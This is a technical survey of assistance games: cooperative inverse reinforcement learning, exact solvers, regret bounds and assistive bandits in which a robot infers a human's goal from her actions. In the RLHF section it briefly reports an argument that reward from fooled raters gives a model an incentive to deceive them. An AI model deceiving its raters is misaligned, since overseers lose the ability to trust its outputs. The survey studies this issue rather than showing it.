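# Solving assistance games with deep learning, 2020 to 2025

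## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping. Two players, a human and a machine, act in the same world and earn the same reward, but at the start only the human knows what earns it. The machine has to work out the goal from what the human does, and it has to start helping before it is sure. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the model between 2007 and 2016, partly to build useful assistants and partly in response to an older worry that a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will pursue it very effectively. For years they could solve such games only when the human had a few possible goals.

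*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger example in the video game Minecraft, where players place and break blocks. A person builds a house from a transparent blueprint laid over the plot. A software assistant can also place and break blocks there, but it never sees the blueprint. When the person outlines a foundation, the assistant digs it out. When the person places the first blocks of a roof, the assistant infers the rest and finishes the roof while the person works on another part of the house. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too tall. The person breaks one block without stating the right height, and the assistant infers the height from that and breaks the other blocks at the same level.

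To be useful here, an assistant has to act before it is certain of the goal, without guessing so freely that the person has to fix its mistakes. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) list what an unsure assistant can do: ask a question, act on the most likely goal, or do something that serves many goals at once. Digging the foundation is an example of the last option, because it requires very little knowledge of the house. They noted that asking was often difficult at the time because the human and the computer had no good common language.

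### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work on assistance games builds on. A game consists of:

- a set of states S, where a state s describes the world at one moment (in the building game, every block in the grid, where the players stand and what they carry);
- two action sets, A^H for the human and A^R for the assistant, which need not be the same;
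- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, fixes the goal of this particular game (here, the blueprint);
- a prior, that is, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which pays both players the same number at each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less.

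The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the prior and see the current state and each other's actions. In the 2016 version, they act simultaneously. Some later versions let the human move first so that the assistant can respond within the same step.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The human's policy π_H takes in the current state and θ. The assistant's policy π_R takes in the whole history of states and actions so far, because a block that the human placed ten moves ago may still be evidence about the plan. The quality of a pair of policies is their joint return:

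J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ], summed over the steps t = 1, …, T

J is the pair's total discounted reward, averaged over everything random, including the human's goal. It includes no separate reward for the assistant learning the goal or the human revealing it. Learning and teaching are valuable only because they lead to more reward later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the way both incentives arise without being explicitly added a key property of the model.

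A best response to a fixed human policy is an assistant policy that maximizes J with that human. This is weaker than an optimal pair of policies, which is the best the two could do if they had agreed on a plan before the human learned θ. Real users and software rarely get the chance to do that, so most of the deep-learning work looks for best responses.

If the human's behaviour is treated as part of how the world changes, the assistant faces a problem for a single decision-maker. An assistant that knew θ would face a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent sees the state of the world, acts and collects reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. An assistant that does not know θ faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ, which stays fixed throughout the game, and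 Laidlaw and colleagues call the problem an assistance POMDP.

An agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe. The belief keeps all the information in the history that matters for choosing good actions, so the assistant can plan from the current state and its belief about θ.

### A belief update with numbers

Suppose that the house has either a flat roof or a pitched one, and that the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 on each. The human has two moves available, one that suits each roof, and makes the matching move with probability 0.8. The other 0.2 covers slips and detours. Now the human makes the pitched-roof move. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each goal by the chance of seeing this move under that goal, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

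P(pitched | move) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

A second pitched-roof move would raise the figure to 0.94. A flat-roof move would take it back to 0.5.

The assistant's best action depends on the rewards. Suppose it can lay one roof block. The reward is 1 for a correct block, −2 for a wrong one, because somebody has to remove it, and 0 for doing nothing. If the pitched roof has probability p, laying a pitched-roof block has an expected reward of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only when p exceeds two thirds. Before the human moved, either kind of block had an expected reward of −0.5, so the best choice was to do nothing. After the move, a pitched-roof block has an expected reward of +0.4, so the assistant should lay it.

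That holds if the assistant has to decide now. If it can keep its block for one more turn, waiting is better. With probability 0.68 the human makes another pitched-roof move, and the block is then worth 0.82. With probability 0.32 the human makes a flat-roof move, the belief falls back to 0.5, and the assistant does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.68 × 0.82, or about 0.56, compared with 0.4 for acting now. A discount factor of 0.7 would reduce the 0.56 to 0.39, making it slightly better to act at once. So even with two goals and one block, the assistant has to consider what it might believe next turn as well as what it believes now.

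The 0.8 had to come from somewhere. A common source is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π_H(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Q is the total reward that a person with goal θ can expect after taking action a in state s. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a β of zero describes someone who acts at random, and that as β grows the person gets closer to always acting optimally. Mistakes remain possible, but they become exponentially less likely as the expected reward they lose increases. With two actions, the 0.8 in the example means that β times the difference between their Q values is about 1.39.

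### Reward learning and RLHF

The usual alternative is reward learning, in which a system first infers a reward function from human feedback or behaviour and then optimises it as a separate step. One long-standing method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour optimal or nearly so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example of making coffee to show why inverse reinforcement learning is not enough to make a robot helpful. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that coffee has value for that person. The robot should not try to get coffee for itself, and its designers can prevent this by making the person's reward its objective. A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone who wanted the robot to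 learn would act differently, showing it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate, and the robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol. Inverse reinforcement learning does not allow for this teaching and asking, because the robot only watches.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of reward learning used to train most of today's chatbots. Developers take a language model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on example answers. Human raters then judge its outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. In an assistance game, the human takes part in the task and acts in the same world as the assistant, instead of only scoring outputs from outside.

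Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF gives a model little incentive to track its uncertainty about what the user wants. If training rewards single replies that raters like, a confident answer tends to score higher than a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better result later in the conversation. They also argue that because raters can be fooled, RLHF creates an incentive to deceive them.

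### Where the idea came from

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described the problem in 2007 as an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli called it a hidden-goal MDP in 2010, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues gave the fullest account in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). They tested the method on twelve graduate students playing two small computer games. In one game, the student crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch something such as wood, food or gold, opening a door at every step, and the assistant tried to open the right door first. Two versions of the assistant saved 55 and 51 per cent of the actions that a perfect player would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. The test was very small, but the assistant achieved a good share of the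 possible saving without being told the goal.

In that model the person is part of the environment. They follow some policy, and the assistant chooses the best response to it. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the human as a second player, who can choose actions partly to inform the assistant. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Hadfield-Menell later described CIRL as the base case of a wider family called assistance games. In the base case, there is one human, who knows exactly what they want and whose goal does not change. "Assistance game" is now the more common name, and many authors use the two interchangeably.

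### Two obstacles

Fern and colleagues had already identified the two difficulties that have shaped the field since: the problem takes a great deal of computation to solve, and the assistant seldom has an accurate model of the person. Eleven years later, Laidlaw and colleagues gave nearly the same two reasons why assistance games had been neglected as a way to train AI assistants.

The roof example shows the computational problem on a small scale. The assistant has to weigh each action by its effect on the world and by what it will learn afterwards, over every sequence of moves that might follow, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. Fern and colleagues avoided most of this computation by calculating the value of each action under each possible goal, then averaging those values according to the assistant's belief about the goal. This method treats the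 goal as if it will be known after one step, so it gives no credit for gathering information. They argued that it often works well enough because people tend to reveal their goals by pursuing them.

It also needs a list of goals to average over. Earlier studies had fewer than twenty goals, but the game used by Laidlaw and colleagues has, by their count, more than 10^400 possible houses, too many for any computer to store in a table. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still describes optimal play as intractable outside special classes of game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods with guarantees for a version that the same two players repeat many times.

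In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on a relative of CIRL recalls that programming a simulated human was pretty easy, but finding the robot's best policy was hard. Programming the human is easy if any behavior will do, but it is also hard to make the simulated human behave like the people the assistant will eventually meet.

A human model plays the human's part during training, because deep reinforcement learning needs far more practice games than volunteers could play. It also determines what the assistant learns to infer from each action, so an error in the model leads to an error in the assistant's belief. In the roof example, an assistant that assumed a β twice the true value would expect the matching move 94 per cent of the time instead of 80. After seeing that move once, it would be 94 per cent sure that the human wanted the pitched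 roof, when it should be only 80 per cent sure.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a case in which the robot's wrong model of the human leaves the human with no way to communicate the goal. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, A or B, starting from two stacked blocks. The only good next move for A is to place a block at the side, while for B the side and the top are equally good. The person wants A and places a block at the side. A robot that models the person as a perfectly rational builder working alone expects this move with probability 1 under A and one half under B, so a belief of 0.25 in A rises only to 0.4. B still comes out as more likely, so the robot builds B. Placing the block on top would have been no better, and the person has no other sensible move. A robot that expects people to consider what it will infer from their moves can take the same side block as a clear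 sign of A.

People vary in whether they choose that way. In the door game, some students took the same path to the goal whatever the assistant did, while others adapted their path to the doors it opened. Before 2025, assistance-game researchers mostly trained assistants with simulated humans that used planning or learning to get high reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such models can behave quite differently from real people. An assistant that is an exact best response to one of these models may therefore still be poor at helping a person.

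## Exact solutions for small games and what can be proved

An assistance game has two decision-makers with different information, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that the problem of finding an optimal pair of policies can be rewritten as a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

### One coordinator in place of two players

The rewriting adds an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see except the human's goal, θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the human a decision rule, which lists one action for every possible goal. A single action wouldn't be enough, because the right one depends on θ. In a cooking game, a rule might be to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The human takes the action listed for her goal. The coordinator knows the rule, so it can work out what her action reveals about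 θ.

In general, problems with several decision-makers who each have private information are even harder than POMDPs, and the known algorithms can take doubly exponential time. The coordinator would have to consider everything that each player might have privately observed so far. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief.

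The difficulty is now the number of actions available to the coordinator. It picks one of |A^H|^|Θ| possible decision rules and an action for the assistant, which makes |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| combinations. If each player has three actions, there are 27 combinations with two goals, 2,187 with six, and more than ten billion with twenty.

The solution also assumes that someone can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this clearly infeasible in reality, but thought the results might help train people to be better teachers.

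### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

They used a game about office supplies to prove that the best way to act alone can be the wrong way to teach. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the assistant's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. An assistant that expects people to work this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00 in total, the assistant concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the assistant's. The same calculation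 favours making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the assistant would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

A simulation gave a similar result. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to act there alone. The expert demonstration went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstration designed to teach visited both valuable areas. Over 500 randomly drawn goals, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. The simulated teacher knew which learning algorithm the robot used, which a real user usually would not.

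### A faster update

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through decision rules. A Bellman update calculates the value of acting now from values already calculated for later steps. Their version works backwards from the end of the game:

1. Take a candidate plan σ for the assistant. It contains an action for now, a^R, and a follow-up plan v(a^H) for each action that the human might take.
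2. Look up the value of each follow-up plan in each state, written α. Here a state s includes the goal θ.
3. For each state, calculate what every human action would lead to: Q_H(s, a^H, σ) = Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · α_v(a^H)(s′), summed over the possible next states s′, where T is the probability of reaching s′.
4. Let the human take the best of these actions, which gives the value of the whole plan: α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max Q_H(s, a^H, σ).
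5. Discard plans that cannot be optimal, and move back one step.

Step 4 works because the human knows θ and the plan under consideration already fixes how the assistant will respond to her. The algorithm can therefore find her best action for each goal separately, instead of trying every list of actions. Only the assistant's |A^R| actions are left to search. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the time and memory each step needs fall by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|.

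They timed both methods on the cooking game. The human wants one of several recipes, and at each step each player adds one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. With two ingredients, each player has three actions.

| Possible recipes | Combinations in the standard method | Standard method | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
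| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Extra ingredients were harder to handle than extra recipes, since each plan needs a follow-up for every human action. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

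For larger games, they combined the update with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which estimates values by simulating many possible continuations. One game they solved had about 10^10 states. With four recipes and four ingredients, the modified search earned an average reward of 0.63 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.43 for ordinary MCTS.

The update can also handle a human who makes mistakes. Step 4 then replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The weights can follow Boltzmann rationality or any other rule based on her Q values.

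### Actions as messages

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues had already solved small games with a human who makes mistakes. These games are difficult because the human's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends in turn on what people with each goal would do. Their method works backwards from the end of the game, and at each step it looks for a fixed point, where the human's choices and the assistant's belief updates are consistent with each other. They call the human pedagogic because she considers what the assistant will learn from her, and the assistant pragmatic because it expects her to do so. They assume that she can work out the assistant's current belief and see its next action before she chooses her own.

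In one game, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that interprets her actions as if she thought it already knew her goal fails to infer that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot infers it, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. Her actions are the same with both robots, but only the pragmatic one helps her finish the soup.

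With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right one 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the human ignores what the robot might infer. With a very unreliable human (β = 1), the rates fell to 29 and 24 per cent, so signalling adds little when most of what the robot sees is noise.

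There can be more than one fixed point. Suppose the human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for a blue object works, and so does pressing blue for a red one, as long as both players use the same convention. If the assistant has computed one convention and the human uses the other, it will fetch the wrong object every time. People tend to settle on the more natural convention, but Fisac and colleagues had not yet built that tendency into their model.

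### Worst cases and easier ones

Finding the assistant's best policy can be very hard even when the human's policy is fixed and known. Fern and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself has no randomness. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists do not expect to find a fast general method for them.

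The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. Each possible goal is one clause of a logical formula. The human and the assistant take turns setting the variables, and the assistant earns a reward if the hidden goal clause ends up true. The human sets her variables at random, so her moves give the assistant no useful information until it is too late to use it. Fern and colleagues called such cases pathological compared with those a real assistant is likely to face.

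They then looked at a more restricted problem, in which the assistant offers help with one particular move before each human move, as in the door game from their experiments. Help that the person accepts earns 1, and a wrong offer carries no penalty. The person always takes a move that suits her goal, and accepts any offer that does. Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule comes close. The assistant offers the move that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most ten wrong offers, however long the task lasts. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the prior, which never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals.

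### Learning over many rounds

In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave guarantees for players who have to learn to work together without having agreed on a plan. In each round, the human sees a new preference and acts. The assistant responds after seeing her action but not her preference. Both players then see the same reward, between 0 and 1. In the original assistance game, however, the assistant cannot see its reward, because the reward could reveal the goal.

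They measure success by assistance regret. With r_t for the reward in round t and α for a fraction between 0 and 1, the regret after T rounds is:

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − Σ r_t

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Their algorithms achieve this with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best fixed pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the learners' average eventually reaches about 0.57 or better. Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so cutting the average regret to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a new assistant policy through her actions, regret grows roughly as √T, and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds.

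The method treats the assistant's policy as a menu, with one response for each human action. The human picks the item she values most under her current preference, so the menu is worth as much to her as its best item. Adding an item to a short menu therefore helps at least as much as adding it to a longer menu that includes everything on the short one. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can approximately maximise them even when there are too many menus to check one by one. These algorithms can also handle the constraint that each human action gets only one response.

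The human also has to follow an algorithm. She uses her past preferences to work out a good pair of policies, one for her and one for the assistant. She then follows her policy and rarely switches to a new pair, which gives the assistant time to learn its own policy from the rewards.

The factor 1 − 1/e is tight for algorithms whose running time per round is polynomial in the numbers of preferences and actions. To prove this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues considered games in which the human's action is only a signal and each assistant response satisfies some of the possible preferences. Choosing a response for each of k signals means choosing k sets that together cover as many preferences as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. An efficient learner with a better factor would imply that RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised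 algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely believed to have none. This limits what an algorithm can guarantee in every game, but the same algorithm may do much better than 63 per cent in an easy game, and a computer with unlimited time could find the best pair exactly.

The guarantees also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. If preferences can react to what the players do, then in some games with three preferences and two human actions, any learners fall short of the best fixed pair by at least one sixth of a point per round. The guarantees do not cover a long task with one lasting goal, such as building a house, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work.

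### Goals that one move can reveal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of longer tasks that an assistant can solve exactly and quickly. In their block-building game, a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone can raise its belief in shape A from b to at most 2b/(1 + b) after seeing a side block. If b starts below one third, the belief stays below one half, however rational the person is.

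The method starts with this simple robot and works out how a person would act if she anticipated its responses. Someone who wants shape B now prefers the top to the side, because a top block makes the robot sure of B. After a side block it still has some belief in A, and since the model lets it make occasional mistakes, it is more likely to finish the wrong shape. A side block must therefore come from someone who wants A. A robot that interprets moves this way can identify either goal after one move.

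One round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair when two conditions hold. Each goal must have best signalling actions that no other goal shares, and using them must not reduce the reward below what it would be if the robot knew the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call these games action-separable. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The office-supplies game fails the second condition because the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up a little reward to send the better signal.

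The result also depends on the person being almost perfectly rational and anticipating the robot's response. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.25 in A, and a person who wants B acts as if she were alone, placing a block at the side half the time. When she places one there, the simple robot would still build B, but the pragmatic robot would take the block as certain evidence for A and build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, but argue that such a robot gives its user more control because it responds more strongly to her actions. That control is useful only to someone who knows, or can learn, how the robot will interpret her moves.

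### Larger goal spaces and real people

The Minecraft game used by Laidlaw and colleagues, with about 10^400 possible houses, is too large for these exact methods. The modified Bellman update calculates values for every goal separately. The algorithms for repeated games take time polynomial in the number of preferences, which is impractical when there are 10^400 of them. An action-separable game needs at least as many human actions as goals. Fern and colleagues' bound on wrong offers grows much more slowly with the number of goals, and is about 1,329 for 10^400 equally likely goals. But it applies only when wrong offers carry no penalty, and in the building game somebody has to remove a misplaced block.

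A proof that a pair of policies is optimal also guarantees nothing if the person does not follow her policy. Malik and colleagues tested this with simulated humans in a cooking game with four recipes. When the human acted to inform the assistant, the pair prepared the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she made mistakes. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she was not. These figures are averages over assistants trained with different models of the human, so much of the benefit came from her teaching. In a pilot study with real people, which they described as very preliminary, Malik and colleagues found some evidence that people do act to inform a robot they are working with, and that an assistant trained to expect this can make better use of it.

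## Assistive bandits: helping people who are still learning what they want

In the assistance games described so far, the human knows her goal exactly, but real people are often less sure. Someone rearranging a desk may have to try several layouts before she finds one she likes, and a robot that treats each layout she tries as a settled preference will draw the wrong conclusions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies how a robot can help someone who is still learning what she wants.

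### Bandits and regret

A multi-armed bandit is a simple model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses one of N arms. Each pull of arm k gives a random reward with an average of μ_k, which the player doesn't know. The averages never change and a pull has no other effects, so the only difficulty is deciding when to try other arms and when to stay with the one that looks best.

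Regret measures how much a player loses by not pulling the best arm every time. If μ* is the best arm's average and a_t is the arm pulled in round t, the regret after T rounds is:

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ_{a_t}), summed over the rounds t = 1, …, T

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give nothing. Every pull of B adds 0.3 to the regret. A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Under the best strategies, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, so it is about twice as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100. No strategy can make regret grow more slowly than that on every bandit.

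In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an arm, based on the pulls and rewards she has seen.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The reward parameters θ are now the properties of the arms, and neither player knows them at the start. The human learns about them from the rewards, and the robot learns only from her suggestions. The robot can never know more about the arms than a player who saw every reward, so the problem is at least as hard as an ordinary bandit. But the robot can always do as well as the human would alone, by pulling whichever arm she suggests. Chan and colleagues studied when it can do better.

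### When the robot can help

They began with a human who already knows the averages and sometimes slips. She suggests arm i with a fixed probability f_i, and the best arm is her most likely suggestion. The robot can simply pull the arm she has suggested most often. Its expected regret is then at most

Σ (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)², summed over the worse arms i,

where f* is the probability that she suggests the best arm. If she suggests A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, the denominator is 0.2 and the bound is 1.5, the cost of five wrong pulls. It stays at 1.5 however long the game lasts, because the chance that B leads the count falls exponentially. An ordinary bandit player can't achieve this on every bandit, so helping someone who knows what she wants is the easier problem.

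A human who is still learning can also be a good guide, if she suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far more often than any other. Chan and colleagues call this policy noisily greedy. On her own, she might give up on a good arm after a few unlucky pulls. The robot can prevent this by continuing to try every arm indefinitely, but in a shrinking share of the rounds. For example, it could explore only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up 1 per cent of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent of the first million. In all other rounds it pulls the arm she has suggested most often. Exploring gives her accurate averages for every arm, so her most frequent suggestion eventually becomes the best arm. The pair is therefore consistent, even though the robot never sees a reward.

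Without the scheduled exploration, the same robot can fail. Chan and colleagues proved this using a bandit with one arm whose value the human knows and one that she has to learn about. For example, the known arm might always give a reward of 0.5, while the unknown arm gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. She tries the unknown arm first, and with probability 0.3 she gets nothing. Her average for it is then zero, so she suggests the known arm. If the robot pulls her most frequent suggestion, and the latest one in a tie, it will pull the known arm in every later round. The pair never tries the better arm again and loses 0.2 per round on average. Averaged over all games, the long-run loss is at least 0.06 per round.

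A purely greedy human would have got stuck in the same way by herself, but this robot can also make things worse for a human who explores. Suppose she suggests a random arm in a tenth of the rounds. Alone, she would keep returning to the unknown arm and eventually discover that it is better. With the robot, those suggestions are in the minority, so it treats them as slips and overrides them, which stops her from learning. The slips of someone who knows the averages are independent and cancel out over time, whereas a learner's early bad luck affects what she tries next.

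### A poor player who is easy to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a rule for bandits whose rewards are either 1 or 0. The human suggests the arm that the robot just pulled if it gave a reward of 1, and a different arm at random if it gave 0. She would play poorly alone because she leaves even the best arm whenever it gives 0. With arms A and B from the earlier example, she would pull B a third of the time and average 0.1 less reward per round than if she always pulled A, however long she played.

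With the right robot, however, the pair can match the best possible regret. The robot remembers which arm it pulled last. If the human suggests that arm again, it must have paid 1, and if she suggests another, it must have paid 0. Before each pull, the robot therefore knows every reward so far, and it can run whatever strategy would be best for an ordinary bandit player. Here is how a short game with two arms might go:

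| Round | Human suggests | Last reward, as the robot infers it | Inferred record (wins/pulls) | Robot pulls | Reward, seen only by the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none yet | none | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | A paid 1 | A 1/1 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | B paid 0 | A 1/1, B 0/1 | A | 0 |
| 4 | B | A paid 0 | A 1/2, B 0/1 | A | 1 |
| 5 | A | A paid 1 | A 2/3, B 0/1 | A | 1 |

She suggests A in both round 2 and round 3, but the robot infers from the first suggestion that A paid and from the second that B didn't. In round 4, she suggests B although B has never paid. The robot infers that A just failed, but pulls A anyway because its record is still better.

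The human doesn't need a sensible strategy for this to work. Chan and colleagues point out that she could suggest one fixed arm after every reward of 1 and another after every reward of 0. They found it surprising that a better learner is not always easier to help, and looked for a general limit. If the robot pulls a wrong arm at time t with probability at most f(t), her suggestions up to then must carry at least

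(1 − f(t)) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 1,024 arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 8 bits. Her suggestions can't carry information that she doesn't have, so the robot also has to let her sample the arms often enough. A robot that always pulls its current best guess can't achieve logarithmic regret.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, found a related limit for an observer who estimates each arm's value by watching a learner, without helping. The observer's error can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the expected number of times the learner pulls the arm. An efficient learner pulls a bad arm only about log T times in T rounds, so lengthening the game from 100 rounds to 10,000 lowers this limit by only about 30 per cent. The timing of exploration also matters, because someone who tries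 arms at random for a fixed period and then settles on one reveals which arm she prefers, but not how much worse the others are.

### Why a recurrent network replaced belief tracking

If the human's strategy is fixed, the robot's problem is a POMDP. The hidden part of the state includes θ and everything the human remembers about past rewards. Chan later described the robot's belief as a probability distribution over the human's own probability distribution, which has many more dimensions than a belief about θ alone.

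After the robot splits 50 pulls as evenly as possible among four arms, it knows how often it pulled each one, but the human might have seen any of more than 33,000 combinations of wins. An explicit belief would give each combination a probability, and a planner would have to work out how those probabilities might change over the remaining rounds. Standard POMDP solvers scaled badly to such problems, and methods that simulate possible futures before every move were too slow for the many games Chan and colleagues wanted to run.

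They used a recurrent neural network instead. In each round, it takes in the robot's last pull and the human's new suggestion, updates an internal memory, and outputs a probability for each arm. Training favours storing whatever information helps the network choose well, and nobody programs the memory to represent a belief.

They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. Training took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulated games with newly drawn arms, for a total of 500,000 games. Because the games were simulated, the training algorithm could use rewards that the network never saw. Chan recalled that he had also run a conventional solver for hours on some of the problems to confirm that the trained policies were optimal. He regretted not including more of those checks in the paper.

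### What the trained robots achieved

The test game had four arms and lasted 50 rounds. Each arm's chance of paying 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner:

- **ε-greedy** suggests the arm with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- **Win-stay-lose-shift** follows the rule described above.
- **Thompson sampling** draws a plausible value for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and suggests the arm with the highest.
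- **Upper credible limit** gives uncertain arms a bonus and adds some randomness. Other researchers had used it to model how people play bandits.
- **Gittins index** is close to the best possible strategy for a single player.

For comparison, they added a noisily optimal human, who knows the arms and sometimes slips.

The first experiment tested how much an observer could infer from five suggestions. For every learner, an observer with the correct model of that learner gave the true θ a higher probability density than an observer who assumed a noisily optimal human. For three of the five learners, the observer who assumed noisy optimality ended up with a less accurate estimate than the uniform distribution it started from.

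In the assistance test, the robot helped the win-stay-lose-shift human reduce her regret to 3.5, close to the best unassisted player's 3.2. The remaining gap came from imperfect training. The next table gives the average change in total reward when a robot trained for one kind of human helps another. A positive number means the human did better than she would have alone.

| Actual human | Robot trained for the right human | Robot trained for ε-greedy | Robot trained for noisily optimal |
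|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

With the right model of each learner, the robot helped all four weaker learners. The Gittins player had almost nothing to gain, so the robot's errors made her slightly worse off. A robot that ignored learning harmed every learner except the upper-credible-limit one, who still got about half the possible benefit. This exception weakens the result somewhat, because the upper-credible-limit learner is the only one of the five that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour.

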